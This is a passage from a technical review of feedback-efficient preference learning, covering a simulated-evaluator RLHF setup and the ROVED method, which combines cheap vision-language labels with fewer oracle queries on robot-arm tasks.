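The tenfold saving comes only partly from selection. The method also collects comparisons on the current model's responses and adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, performance collapsed after a number of batches. Every prompt gets exactly one comparison, so the method chooses which two responses to show but not whether to ask for a comparison.

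The evaluator was another simplification. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and the team drew the verdict from the Bradley-Terry formula. The comparison oracle assumes a hidden reward, a known link and independent verdicts. This setup guaranteed all three, but they may not hold when people make the comparisons.

In robotics, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, combined expensive verdicts with a cheap source of poor ones. Their system, ROVED, uses a model that measures how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". Adding up these scores over two short clips gives a provisional verdict on which clip is better. ROVED then checks the verdict against its current reward model:

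- If the two roughly agree, it keeps the verdict.
- If they disagree very strongly, it reverses the verdict.
- If the disagreement lies in between, the pair can go to the expensive evaluator, which Ghosh and colleagues call the oracle.

The system starts with 250 oracle verdicts. Then it draws 128 pairs at a time and sends at most 32 to the oracle until the budget runs out. The answers also improve the image model, so its later provisional verdicts are better.

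Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, with five runs each. They compared it with PEBBLE, an established method that gets every verdict from the oracle. On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle verdicts. It needed 63.5% fewer for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When the image model had already been trained on a related task, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer verdicts, in the best case 2,500 instead of 25,000.

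Part of this saving comes from using verdicts that don't come from the oracle, rather than from choosing which pairs to send to it. When Ghosh and colleagues sent the oracle randomly chosen pairs, ROVED could still do better than PEBBLE with the same number of oracle verdicts, though it did worse than the full version. They don't say whether people or a program supplied the oracle's verdicts in the main experiments. In a further test with a large vision-language model as the oracle, ROVED used 10,000 queries instead of 20,000 and performed no worse.

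ROVED's rule for querying the oracle also has a weakness that P2R's rule lacks. ROVED accepts a provisional label when the image model and the reward model agree, but the reward model was trained partly on the image model's labels. If both make the same mistake, ROVED never sends the pair to the oracle. P2R avoids this problem if its assumptions hold, because the true reward function is then among those that must agree before P2R skips the oracle.
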